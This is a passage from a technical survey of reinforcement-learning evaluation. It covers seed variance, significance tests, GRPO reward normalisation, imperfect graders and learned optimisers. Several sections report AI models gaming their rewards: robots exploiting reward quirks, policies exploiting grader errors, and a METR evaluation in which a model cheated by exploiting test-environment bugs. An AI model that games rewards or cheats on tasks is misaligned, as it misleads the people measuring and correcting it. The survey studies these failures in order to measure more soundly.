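The Baselines version of TRPO was the best of the three on Hopper and the worst on HalfCheetah. A new method that scored 1,500 on HalfCheetah would score seven times as high as one version of TRPO but lower than another. The best average returns reported for TRPO on HalfCheetah also varied across published papers, from 2,889 to 4,855.

Five seeds are few, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this wide. The programs differ in ways that papers often don't report. The rllab version of TRPO, for example, estimates returns with a linear formula, while the others use a neural network. An algorithm's name can therefore refer to several programs, and a gain that a paper credits to a new idea may come from one of these unreported differences.

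An agent could also earn high returns while behaving poorly. In the Swimmer task, a robot that curls up and flails without swimming properly earns a return of about 130. PPO averaged 107, and only TRPO averaged more than 130. On Hopper, DDPG learned to stay upright until the time limit and collect the survival bonus. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommend showing videos of the trained policy as well as its returns.

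### Random search over a hundred seeds

If small details matter this much, a very simple method with well-chosen details might compete with complicated ones. Mania, Guy and Recht, in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, tested this on six simulated robots. Their policy has no neural network. It multiplies the state by a matrix of weights to get the action. At each round the program picks several random changes δ to the weights and runs two episodes for each, one with δ added and one with δ subtracted. It then updates the weights by

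α/(b·σ) × sum of (r₊ − r₋)·δ

where r₊ and r₋ are the total rewards of the two episodes, b is the number of changes in the sum, α is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

Dividing by σ makes the method insensitive to reward scale. If every reward is ten times as large, r₊ − r₋ and σ both grow tenfold and the update stays the same. The division also helps within a single run. Once the simulated humanoid walks well, a small change to its weights can make it fall, so the rewards in one round vary widely. Mania and colleagues found that without the division, the updates would eventually have become a thousand times as large as at the start.

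They first evaluated random search on three seeds, as had two of the papers they compared it with. With three seeds, it matched or beat most published results for neural-network methods. They then ran it on 100 new seeds with the same settings. It succeeded about 70% of the time on five of the robots, but only 20% of the time on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. Some of the failed runs were slow and would have succeeded with more training. In others, the robot settled on a poor way of moving. Some humanoids, for example, hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

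The Walker2d result shows how three seeds can mislead. If each seed had a 20% chance of success, all three would succeed less than 1% of the time. But the researchers had tried a grid of settings and kept the ones that reached the target score fastest on those three seeds, which favoured settings that got lucky on them. The experiment does not show how the neural-network methods would have done on 100 seeds. Random search needed at least 15 times less computation, which made the larger test feasible.

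Implementation details also account for much of random search's speed. In one version, each update ignores the random changes that gave the lowest rewards. This cut the average number of episodes needed on Walker2d from 89,600 to 24,000 but added a setting to tune. Mania and colleagues point out that such counts leave out the episodes spent on tuning. They also removed the survival bonus from the training reward for four of the robots and restored it when they scored the policies. If the competing methods trained with the bonus, some of random search's advantage may come from a better training reward.

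### How many runs are enough

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often a comparison between algorithms gives the wrong result. In their opening example, they compared the same DDPG program with itself on HalfCheetah, using five seeds for each side, and a standard test found a significant difference (p = 0.031).

To measure how common such false alarms are, they repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested each pair for a difference. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in 5% of cases. With five runs per group, the rate was slightly above 5% for Welch's t-test and about 10% for a bootstrap test.

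Welch's test divides the difference between the two averages by its estimated uncertainty:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/N + s₂²/N)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups and N is the number of runs in each. The difference counts as significant if t exceeds a threshold, which is higher for small N. A bootstrap test instead draws thousands of new samples from the observed runs, allowing repeats, and checks how much the difference between the averages varies. This fails with few runs because the new samples can contain only scores that have already occurred. If 30% of runs fail but none of the five observed runs did, no bootstrap sample will contain a failure either.

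Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs. Henderson and colleagues had recommended it and used it on five runs, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

A test can also miss a real difference. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, one of which explores by adding noise to the actions and the other by adding noise to the network's parameters. In five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. This gives

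t = 1,382 / √((1,341² + 990²)/5) ≈ 1.85

In a one-sided test with five runs each, t must exceed about 1.9 for a difference to count as significant. If the true difference is 1,382 points, the test has a 51% chance of missing it. With ten runs each, the chance drops to 19%. When the researchers trained ten agents of each kind, both tests found a significant difference.

Researchers can use this calculation, called a power analysis, to work out how many runs they need before they start. It requires the standard deviations, which a small pilot study often underestimates. In one example, a researcher who needs 17 runs would settle for 7 because the pilot underestimated the variation in results. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend doing at least 20 runs in the pilot, using more runs in the main study than the calculation gives, and setting a significance threshold stricter than 5%. Researchers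 who test many tasks also have to allow for the number of tests. If two algorithms are equally good on 20 tasks, the chance of finding at least one significant difference at the 5% threshold is 64%.

Another response is to choose a summary that a few extreme runs can't distort. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose three of ten runs score 0 and seven score 1,000. The ordinary mean is 700, the median is 1,000 and the interquartile mean is 900. With only two failures, the interquartile mean is 1,000, the same as if every run had succeeded. The interquartile mean summarizes typical performance well, but anyone who has to rely on a single training run also needs to know the failure rate.

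### A fragile agent or a fragile measurement

A single trained agent's score can also vary from one episode to the next. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each. They then had each agent play 100 episodes with no further learning.

In Breakout, PPO agents averaged 209 points with a standard error of 3, but the scores of individual games covered almost the whole range possible in the first level. The standard error describes only how well the average is known. In Q*bert, individual A2C agents had two typical scores, one low and one high, and rarely scored near their average of 2,425. In Space Invaders, scores clustered around two values only when the researchers combined the results from all the seeds.

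In another example, agents trained with different seeds all had nearly the same spread of scores. A researcher who watched each agent play only a few games might have concluded that training was unstable, although it had produced equally good agents every time.

A simple formula separates the two sources of variation. If R training runs each produce an agent that plays E episodes, the variance of the overall average is

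B/R + W/(R·E)

where B is the variance between agents and W is the variance between episodes of one agent. The table gives the resulting standard deviation of the average in two invented cases. One agent's scores have a standard deviation of 300 between episodes in both.

| Runs and episodes | Agents differ by 300 | Agents differ by 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, 10 episodes each | 141 | 44 |
| 5 runs, 100 episodes each | 135 | 19 |
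| 10 runs, 10 episodes each | 99 | 31 |

Researchers can get a precise average with little computation by letting each agent play more episodes if the agents perform similarly. But if the agents differ a lot, extra episodes hardly help, and researchers need more training runs to get a reliable average.

Recording more games makes the average score more precise, but the Q*bert agents will still alternate between good and bad games. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores for a few seeds. They also warn against choosing an agent by its highest score, because this favours agents with erratic scores over agents that are better on average.

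### Reasoning gains in language models

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to make language models better at solving mathematical problems, typically by rewarding correct final answers. They often report results on AIME, an American mathematics competition with only 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, first tested how stable such scores are. They evaluated nine small models 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls which words the model samples. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 points on the 40-problem AMC 2023. Since the models were unchanged, this variation comes from the measurement.

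Variation this large is expected with so few problems. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each of 30 problems, the standard deviation of its score would be √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or 8.4 points. Real models solve some problems nearly every time and others never, which reduces the variation. For R1-Distill, one of the models, the standard deviation was 4.8 points. Averaging ten evaluations reduces this to 1.5 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten for small benchmarks.

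Other settings mattered about as much:

- Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, moved scores by up to 15 points.
- Running the same model on different computer clusters moved the AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds.
- Switching between two evaluation programs made no difference for one model, but lowered another's score from 22.2 to 17.7.
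- Limiting the length of answers lowered scores, because the program cut off solutions before they were finished.

Hardware can affect a fixed model's output because different chips round intermediate results slightly differently. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of a long solution then depends on that word.

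Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models under one procedure, with ten seeds for the small benchmarks. Developers had made many of these models by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's answers. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain. The Open-RS developers had averaged 32 answers per problem, so the discrepancy is more likely due to differences between the evaluation procedures than to chance in sampling.

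The table compares six models with the models they started from, using the averages from the standard procedure. Each gain has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 3 points.

| Model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill 1.5B | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 |
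| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 10.0 | −0.9 |

Only DeepScaleR kept its full gain on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to overfitting, which could happen if developers checked AIME 2024 scores while deciding which version of a model to publish. The 2025 problems were also harder. Qwen2.5-Math solved 9% of them before reinforcement learning, compared with 21% of the 2024 problems, so a small improvement might not show up in the 2025 scores.

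Some of the conclusions depend on the choice of statistical test. The researchers describe STILL-3 as showing no significant improvement. Its 6-point gain on AIME 2024 would be significant by Welch's test (t = 2.6) if it were the only comparison, but not after correcting for tests of nine R1-Distill-based models on six benchmarks.

The gains were much clearer when developers started from models with no previous training in answering such questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, Oat-Zero used reinforcement learning to raise the score of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model from 51.7% to 73.5%. The instruction-tuned version already available from Qwen's developers did about as well, with 74.7%.

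All these error bars come from repeated tests of one published set of weights for each model. They don't show how much the results would vary if the developers trained the model again with another seed. Ten evaluations of DeepScaleR can establish that the published model is better than R1-Distill, but not that its training method would reliably produce another model as good.

### Repeated runs in agent training

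Few projects train a large model more than once with the same method. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues did so in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (2026), while studying which tasks are best for training language models to fix software and operate a computer through text commands. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on eight collections of tasks with the same algorithm and settings, and rewarded it only when its solution passed every test.

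The average score over three benchmarks ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%, a difference of 7.6 points. Repeated runs of the same training varied by 2.0 points. The researchers conclude that the choice of tasks affects scores much more than chance does.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the gap between the best and worst of eight runs is larger than the typical variation of one run. If 2.0 points were the standard deviation, the best and worst of eight equally good collections would differ by 5.7 points on average. If 2.0 points were the gap between the best and worst of three repeated runs, they would differ by about 3.4 points on average.

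The winner, a set of short programming problems called pymethods2test, scored about 6 points above the average of the other seven collections. The scores of those seven have a standard deviation of only about 1 point, so chance alone is unlikely to move scores by much more than that, and the winner's lead is probably real.

The order of the other collections is much less certain. The third-best and the worst are only 2.1 points apart. Three of the eight runs ended at or below about 15.1%, the score of the model before reinforcement learning. A researcher would need to repeat the runs to choose between those collections.

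### Which problems have eased

Reward scale is easier to handle than it was in 2017 because algorithms such as Pop-Art and random search can now adjust to it automatically. Designers still have to balance the terms within a reward, because dividing the total by a constant leaves their proportions unchanged.

Sharing code and trained models has also helped. Henderson and colleagues had to retrain every agent and often couldn't tell why their scores differed from the published ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues could download the exact models other groups had described and test them all the same way. They released their own software as a container, which packages it with the right version of every program it needs.

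Evaluation habits have improved unevenly. DeepSeek averaged scores over 64 answers per problem for its R1 models, and DeepScaleR's developers averaged over 16. The developers of some other models in the same survey reported results from a single answer per problem.

Starting from a capable model can prevent runs in which the agent never finds any reward. When Raoof and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to an 8-billion-parameter model, its score rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%. When they first trained the model on successful examples, reinforcement learning raised its score from 15.1% to 21.7%. Robot arms also learned more easily from sparse rewards when they started near success.

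Studies still use too few training runs. Lee and colleagues used three runs per task for their reward-design system in 2026, no more than many papers used in 2017. For language models, the obstacle is computing time. The best run by Raoof and colleagues used 24 graphics processors for about 46 hours, or about 1,100 processor-hours. If every run took as much, the 20-run pilot that Colas and colleagues recommend would take about 177,000 processor-hours if repeated on each of the eight collections of tasks. Training three times on each of the top two collections would take about 6,600 processor-hours and would test whether the best one still leads.

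## Language-model training: graders, penalties and normalised rewards

The reasoning models that Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested had learned from a reward for correct answers. Language models go through much the same training loop as the robot arm. The state is the question plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the episode ends when the answer is complete. The whole answer usually gets a single reward from a grader, which is a program or another model. Before using the reward to update the policy, the algorithm often compares it with the rewards of other answers, rescales it and subtracts a penalty, and each of these steps can change what the model learns.

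### Preference models and checkable answers

Nobody can write a program that checks whether a reply is helpful or polite. To grade these qualities, developers ask people to compare pairs of replies, then train a reward model on their choices, much as McKinney and colleagues did with pairs of simulated movements. They use the reward model's scores to train the language model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

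A program can grade mathematics and programming responses by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or running the code against a set of tests. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest version, a reward of 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Such rewards are inexpensive and need no human judges.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, found that graders still make errors. Programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Tests for code more often accept wrong programs, because they cover too few cases. Language models used as graders also tend to accept wrong answers.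 On MATH-500, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

### The penalty for drifting

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

E[R(q, o)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where q is the question, o the answer, R the reward, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. KL is the average of log(π(o)/π_ref(o)) over answers that the policy writes. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start therefore costs 2.3β.

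The penalty sets how much reward it takes to move the policy. The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(o)·exp(R/β)

With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the starting odds of one answer over another by 2.7, and an advantage of 0.5 multiplies them by 148. A small error in the reward can therefore have a large effect when β is small.

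Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers that the reward model scores accurately. They dropped it for their rule-based reward because a rule doesn't become less accurate when the policy changes. Dropping it also saves the memory and computation needed to run the starting model alongside the policy.

Their argument is sound for an exact check but weaker for the imperfect graders that developers use. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. That measurement comes from outside reinforcement learning, but a policy that improves during training could cause the same decline.

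### How a preference model's error grows

A reward model learns from answers that earlier models wrote, and then scores the answers of a policy that keeps changing. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, call this mismatch reward shift and prove a limit on the harm it can do. Let L be the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data that trained it. The policy's average score under the reward model can then differ from its average true reward by at most

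C·√L, where C = √(1 + χ²)

χ² is the measure Laidlaw and colleagues used in their penalty, but here it compares the policy's questions and answers with those in the reward model's training data.

To prove the bound, let e be the reward model's error on an answer, and let w be how often the policy writes that answer divided by how often it appears in the training data. The average error on the policy's answers equals the average of w·e over the training data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(average of w²) × √(average of e²), and these two factors are C and √L.

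In a hypothetical example, rewards lie between 0 and 1, √L is 0.1, and 1% of the training answers contain long lists. The policy then learns to write long lists more often.

| Share of the policy's answers with long lists | C | Largest possible average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 0.90 |

The error comes close to this limit if the reward model is perfect on ordinary answers but scores every long list one point too high. Its average error on the training data is then small because long lists are rare there, but a policy that writes long lists half the time gets an average score 0.5 points too high. If the reward model is instead wrong by 0.1 on every answer, the error in the average score is at most 0.1 whatever the policy writes. The error in a policy's average score therefore depends on which answers the reward model gets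 wrong, and L doesn't measure that.

The analysis is mathematical and doesn't show how close real reward models come to the limit. If the policy writes something that could never have appeared in the training data, C is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee. Developers also can't measure L directly, because people's choices between answers don't reveal the true rewards.

Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers or keeping the policy close to the old data lowers C. A change in the questions can also raise it. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of one factor for the questions and another for the answers, so if both factors are 2, the error can be multiplied by up to 4.

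Engineers sometimes clip the log ratio in the drift penalty, because a few extreme values can destabilise training. With a limit of 5, the penalty stops growing once an answer has become about 148 times as likely, so an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely gets the same penalty. Tang and colleagues point out that more data doesn't remove this difference between the clipped objective and the intended one.

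### GRPO's normalised reward

PPO needs a second network to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out, which is expensive for a large language model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids this by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing them with one another. Each answer gets the weight

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and every token in the answer gets the same weight in PPO's clipped surrogate loss.

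If the model writes eight answers and one is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331, so the correct answer gets a weight of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65. If four are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and each correct answer gets a weight of 1. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which makes these weights 2.47 and 0.94.

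| Correct answers out of eight | Weight of each correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer | Reward minus mean, for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Subtracting the mean already gives a rare correct answer more weight than a common one. Dividing by the standard deviation then multiplies all the weights by 3 when one or seven of eight answers are correct, but only by 2 when four are. The division therefore increases the weight of very hard and very easy questions by 50% relative to questions the model gets right half the time. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, objects that the division favours these questions over the evenly balanced ones, which carry the most information.

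The division also changes the goal. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. The average update raises p without the division, but with it, given large groups and no clipping, the average update raises 2·arcsin(√p). Suppose a change in the policy raises p from 1% to 8% on one question and lowers it from 55% to 45% on another. The normalised objective gains 0.37 on the first question and loses 0.20 on the second, so it rises overall even though average accuracy falls from 28% to 26.5%.

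A developer who cares most about hard questions might accept that trade, but normalisation gives just as much extra weight to very easy questions, so it isn't a good way to express that preference.

If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves such groups out. *EFRame* (2025) points out that these groups can do harm when the reward has several terms. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but four get a bonus of 0.01 for being short. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.005, so the short answers get a weight of 1 and the long ones −1, the same weights that four correct and four wrong answers would get. The length bonus, which the designer meant to be a hundred times less important than correctness, then has the full effect of a correctness reward on that question.

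### The length bias

GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens in each answer. Suppose two wrong answers both have a weight of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. Each token in the short answer gets −0.01 and each token in the long one gets −0.001, so the long answer is penalised less per token. Similarly, a short correct answer is reinforced more per token than a long one. Training therefore favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

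Liu and colleagues described this bias in 2025. It matters because developers often took the growth in answer length during training, most famously in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, as a sign that the model was learning to reason more thoroughly. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reported the same bias and traced much of it to wrong answers. Training on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone.

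Liu and colleagues propose a correction, Dr. GRPO, that removes both divisions. The weight becomes the reward minus the group mean, and the loss is divided by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by the length of each answer. They compared it with ordinary GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. With GRPO, the answers kept growing even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers on the test benchmarks, with about the same accuracy.

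Answers still grew longer at first under both methods as the reward rose, so the bias doesn't explain all of the growth. The comparison also changed both divisions at once, so it can't separate their effects, although one would expect fixing the length term to shorten wrong answers.

Using PPO instead of GRPO wouldn't necessarily have avoided the problem. PPO's published formula doesn't divide by the length of the answer, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined. This is another example of the gap Castro describes between an algorithm on paper and the code people run.

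### Random errors in the grader

Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict with probability p, regardless of the answer. A correct answer then receives an average reward of 1 − p, and a wrong one receives p. If p is 20%, these are 0.8 and 0.2. The correct answer still ranks higher as long as p is below 50%, so the best policy stays the same. But the gap between the average rewards shrinks to 1 − 2p, which slows learning. If the grader accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones at different rates, the gap is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, and the ranking holds as long as the gap is positive.

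Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much of this error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, using a group of 16 answers per problem, and scored it with accurate tests on 90 other problems. During training, they reversed the test results for a whole group with a fixed probability, making a new random draw each time a problem came up. The score, roughly the average percentage of tests passed, was 48.7 before training.

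| Groups reversed | Training runs | Average best score | Difference from no errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 90.0 | – |
| 5% | 3 | 88.8 | −1.2 (−5.9 to +3.5) |
| 10% | 6 | 89.4 | −0.6 (−2.6 to +1.4) |
| 20% | 4 | 89.6 | −0.4 (−2.0 to +1.2) |
| 30% | 4 | 88.0 | −2.0 (−3.7 to −0.4) |
| 40% | 4 | 81.7 | −8.3 (−13.7 to −3.0) |
| 50% | 4 | 59.9 | −30.1 (−48.1 to −12.2) |

The loss was small up to 30%, but the intervals allow for larger losses, and each of the 90 validation problems is worth 1.1 points. The intervals cover only the variation between training runs, so a different set of 90 problems could give different results. The comparison also uses each run's best score, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they compared all the runs at two fixed points late in training.

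When 50% of the test results were reversed, they carried no information on average, but the model still improved on its starting score. The penalty for answers without a proper code block was never reversed, so the model could still learn the format.

Reversing the grades of a whole group is a mild error because it changes every weight A to −A. If this happens with probability p, the average weight is (1 − 2p)·A, so the answers keep their order on average as long as p is below one half. Errors in single answers can change that order. In a group of eight answers with one correct, a grader that misjudges each answer with 10% probability has a 52% chance of accepting at least one wrong answer. In the experiments, reversing 10% of single answers gave a best score of 86.4, from only two runs, compared with 89.1 for reversing 10% of whole groups.

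Tolerance of reward errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed for 30% of questions. The simple formula predicts only slower learning for both models.

### Errors that create a new target

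When a grader's errors depend on what the answer contains, more training doesn't average them out, because the grader makes the same mistake each time. The model is instead trained towards a new goal, defined by the grader's scores.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give a rule for when this does harm. After a small update of size η, the true reward changes by approximately

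η × covariance of the true reward and the training score

where the covariance is taken over the answers that the policy currently writes. Symmetric random error multiplies the covariance by 1 − 2p, so below 50% it stays positive. A systematic error can make it negative, and then each update that raises the score lowers the true reward.

They illustrate this with a model that can give only two answers. Suppose the good answer starts with a probability of 99%, but the grader scores the bad one 0.1 higher. With η = 1, each update multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e^0.1, or about 1.1. After 20 updates, the bad answer has a probability of only 7%, which a developer might not notice. Its probability reaches 50% after 46 updates and 99% after 92.

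This can happen only if the policy sometimes writes the bad answer. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can find an error and repeat it. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that the policy can trigger make it stall or collapse. A systematic error that the policy can't exploit does damage more gradually. In one study, replacing reference answers with the model's own mistakes lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

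Plesner and colleagues also tried language models as graders. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy reached a best score of 87.1. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, its score on the validation problems peaked early at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the grader's own scores on the training problems kept rising. We would expect this pattern if the smaller grader had given the policy a new target. But there was only one run with each grader, and the rising and falling scores came from different sets of problems.

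Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is not enough to choose a grader. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They recommend measuring a grader's errors on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

The covariance rule also applies when every part of the reward is correct but the parts compete. Lu and Jiang rewarded models for accuracy, brevity and clarity together. When they combined the rewards in a simple weighted sum, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave shorter and clearer answers, but its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 14.9 percentage points from its peak, to 35.8%. Their method raises the weight of any goal whose covariance with the training signal gets too low. With it, accuracy fell by 10.1 points, to 43.5%. On a Qwen3 model of similar size, most of the methods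 they compared improved all three qualities, so whether a reward harms accuracy can depend on the model.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training with random rewards sometimes improves a model, although it shouldn't, because a coin-toss reward gives every answer an average weight of zero. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

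Clipping in the surrogate loss is one possible reason that random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math. Because the clipping limit is proportional to a token's current probability, it holds back rare tokens but lets a token at 90% rise to 100%. Random updates may then favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style resembling program code, which helps it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper argues that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal, and it found gains in models outside the Qwen family too.

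Qwen2.5-Math-7B's earlier training data may also have included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards shift the model towards recalling memorised answers.

Prompt format complicates all these explanations. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning. It scored 69.0% on MATH-500 with the bare question, 50.6% with its developers' template and 0% with the DeepSeek-R1-Zero template. Some of the apparent gain from training could come from recovering abilities that an unsuitable template had suppressed.

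*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the input affects training even when the reward is meaningless. When an OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on questions made of random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

The cause is still in dispute, but a developer who invents a reward, trains a Qwen model with it and sees a gain of 20 points can't assume that the reward contained useful information. Good controls would be training the same model with random rewards and training a model from another family. These controls matter for much of the field, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model, some alongside models from other families.

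### Training for one answer and using many

Even an accurate grader can reward something different from what users need. Programmers often have a model write many programs for a task and keep one that passes the tests. In that case, the useful measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs is correct. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, while another has an independent 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both earn an average reward of 0.5, but with ten attempts per task, the first solves 50% of the tasks and the second solves 99.9%.

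In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding each correct program separately tends to make a model write near-copies of the same solution. After this training, the programs for a task were more alike in 57% of comparisons with the untrained model and less alike in 36%. The researchers then added a reward for programs that differed from the others in their group. Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, the success rate within ten attempts (pass@10) rose by 19.7 points with this addition and by 11.5 without it. The success rate for single attempts (pass@1) also rose more, by 16.4 points instead of 9.5.

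### How the treatment of cheating changes a result

Like reward designers, researchers who evaluate a finished model have to decide what counts as success. One example is the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that METR (2026), a non-profit research group, published on June 26. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here is measured by how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

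METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies not allowed in the task. The model cheated in some attempts, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

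An invented example shows how the same attempts can give such different results. On ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours, a model solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are left out and 70% if they count as success. The time horizon is then below, equal to or above 16 hours, respectively.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which could underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

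## Reinforcement learning used to build or act as an optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a neural network's parameters. Engineers normally write this rule by hand, and the usual choice is Adam or its variant AdamW, but researchers have also trained small neural networks to do the job. These learned optimisers need a reward or loss of their own. Ideally, it would measure how well the optimiser trains large models over many thousands of steps, but learning from that measure would require thousands of such training runs, which is too much computation. Reinforcement learning agents that design neural networks or lay out computer chips face a similar problem.

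### An optimiser as an agent

*Learning to Optimize* (Li and Malik, 2016) treats a training run as an episode in which the agent is the optimiser and the environment is the model it trains.

- State: the gradients from the last 25 steps, and how much the loss has changed since each of them.
- Action: the vector to add to the model's parameters.
- Reward: minus the loss after the update.

In this scheme, ordinary gradient descent is one fixed policy that always outputs the latest gradient times a negative constant. Li and Malik replaced it with a network of 50 hidden units. They summed the loss over all steps without a discount, because early and late steps often matter equally.

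They trained the policy on 90 small classification problems, with 20 runs of 40 steps on each. The learning algorithm, guided policy search, alternates between finding better sequences of updates and training the policy to imitate them. The first sequences came from gradient descent with momentum, tuned separately for each problem. On 100 new problems, the learned optimiser beat three standard methods at almost every step, and it kept working well beyond 40 steps. L-BFGS, a classical method that suits such problems, ended with slightly lower losses. These averages exclude the 6% of problems on which L-BFGS or another standard method diverged or oscillated, which makes the standard methods look slightly better than they were.

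In *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets*, Li and Malik (2017) trained an optimiser on a network that was learning to read handwritten digits. They report that it also worked on networks trained on photographs of faces and everyday objects.

### Summed loss, final loss and held-out loss

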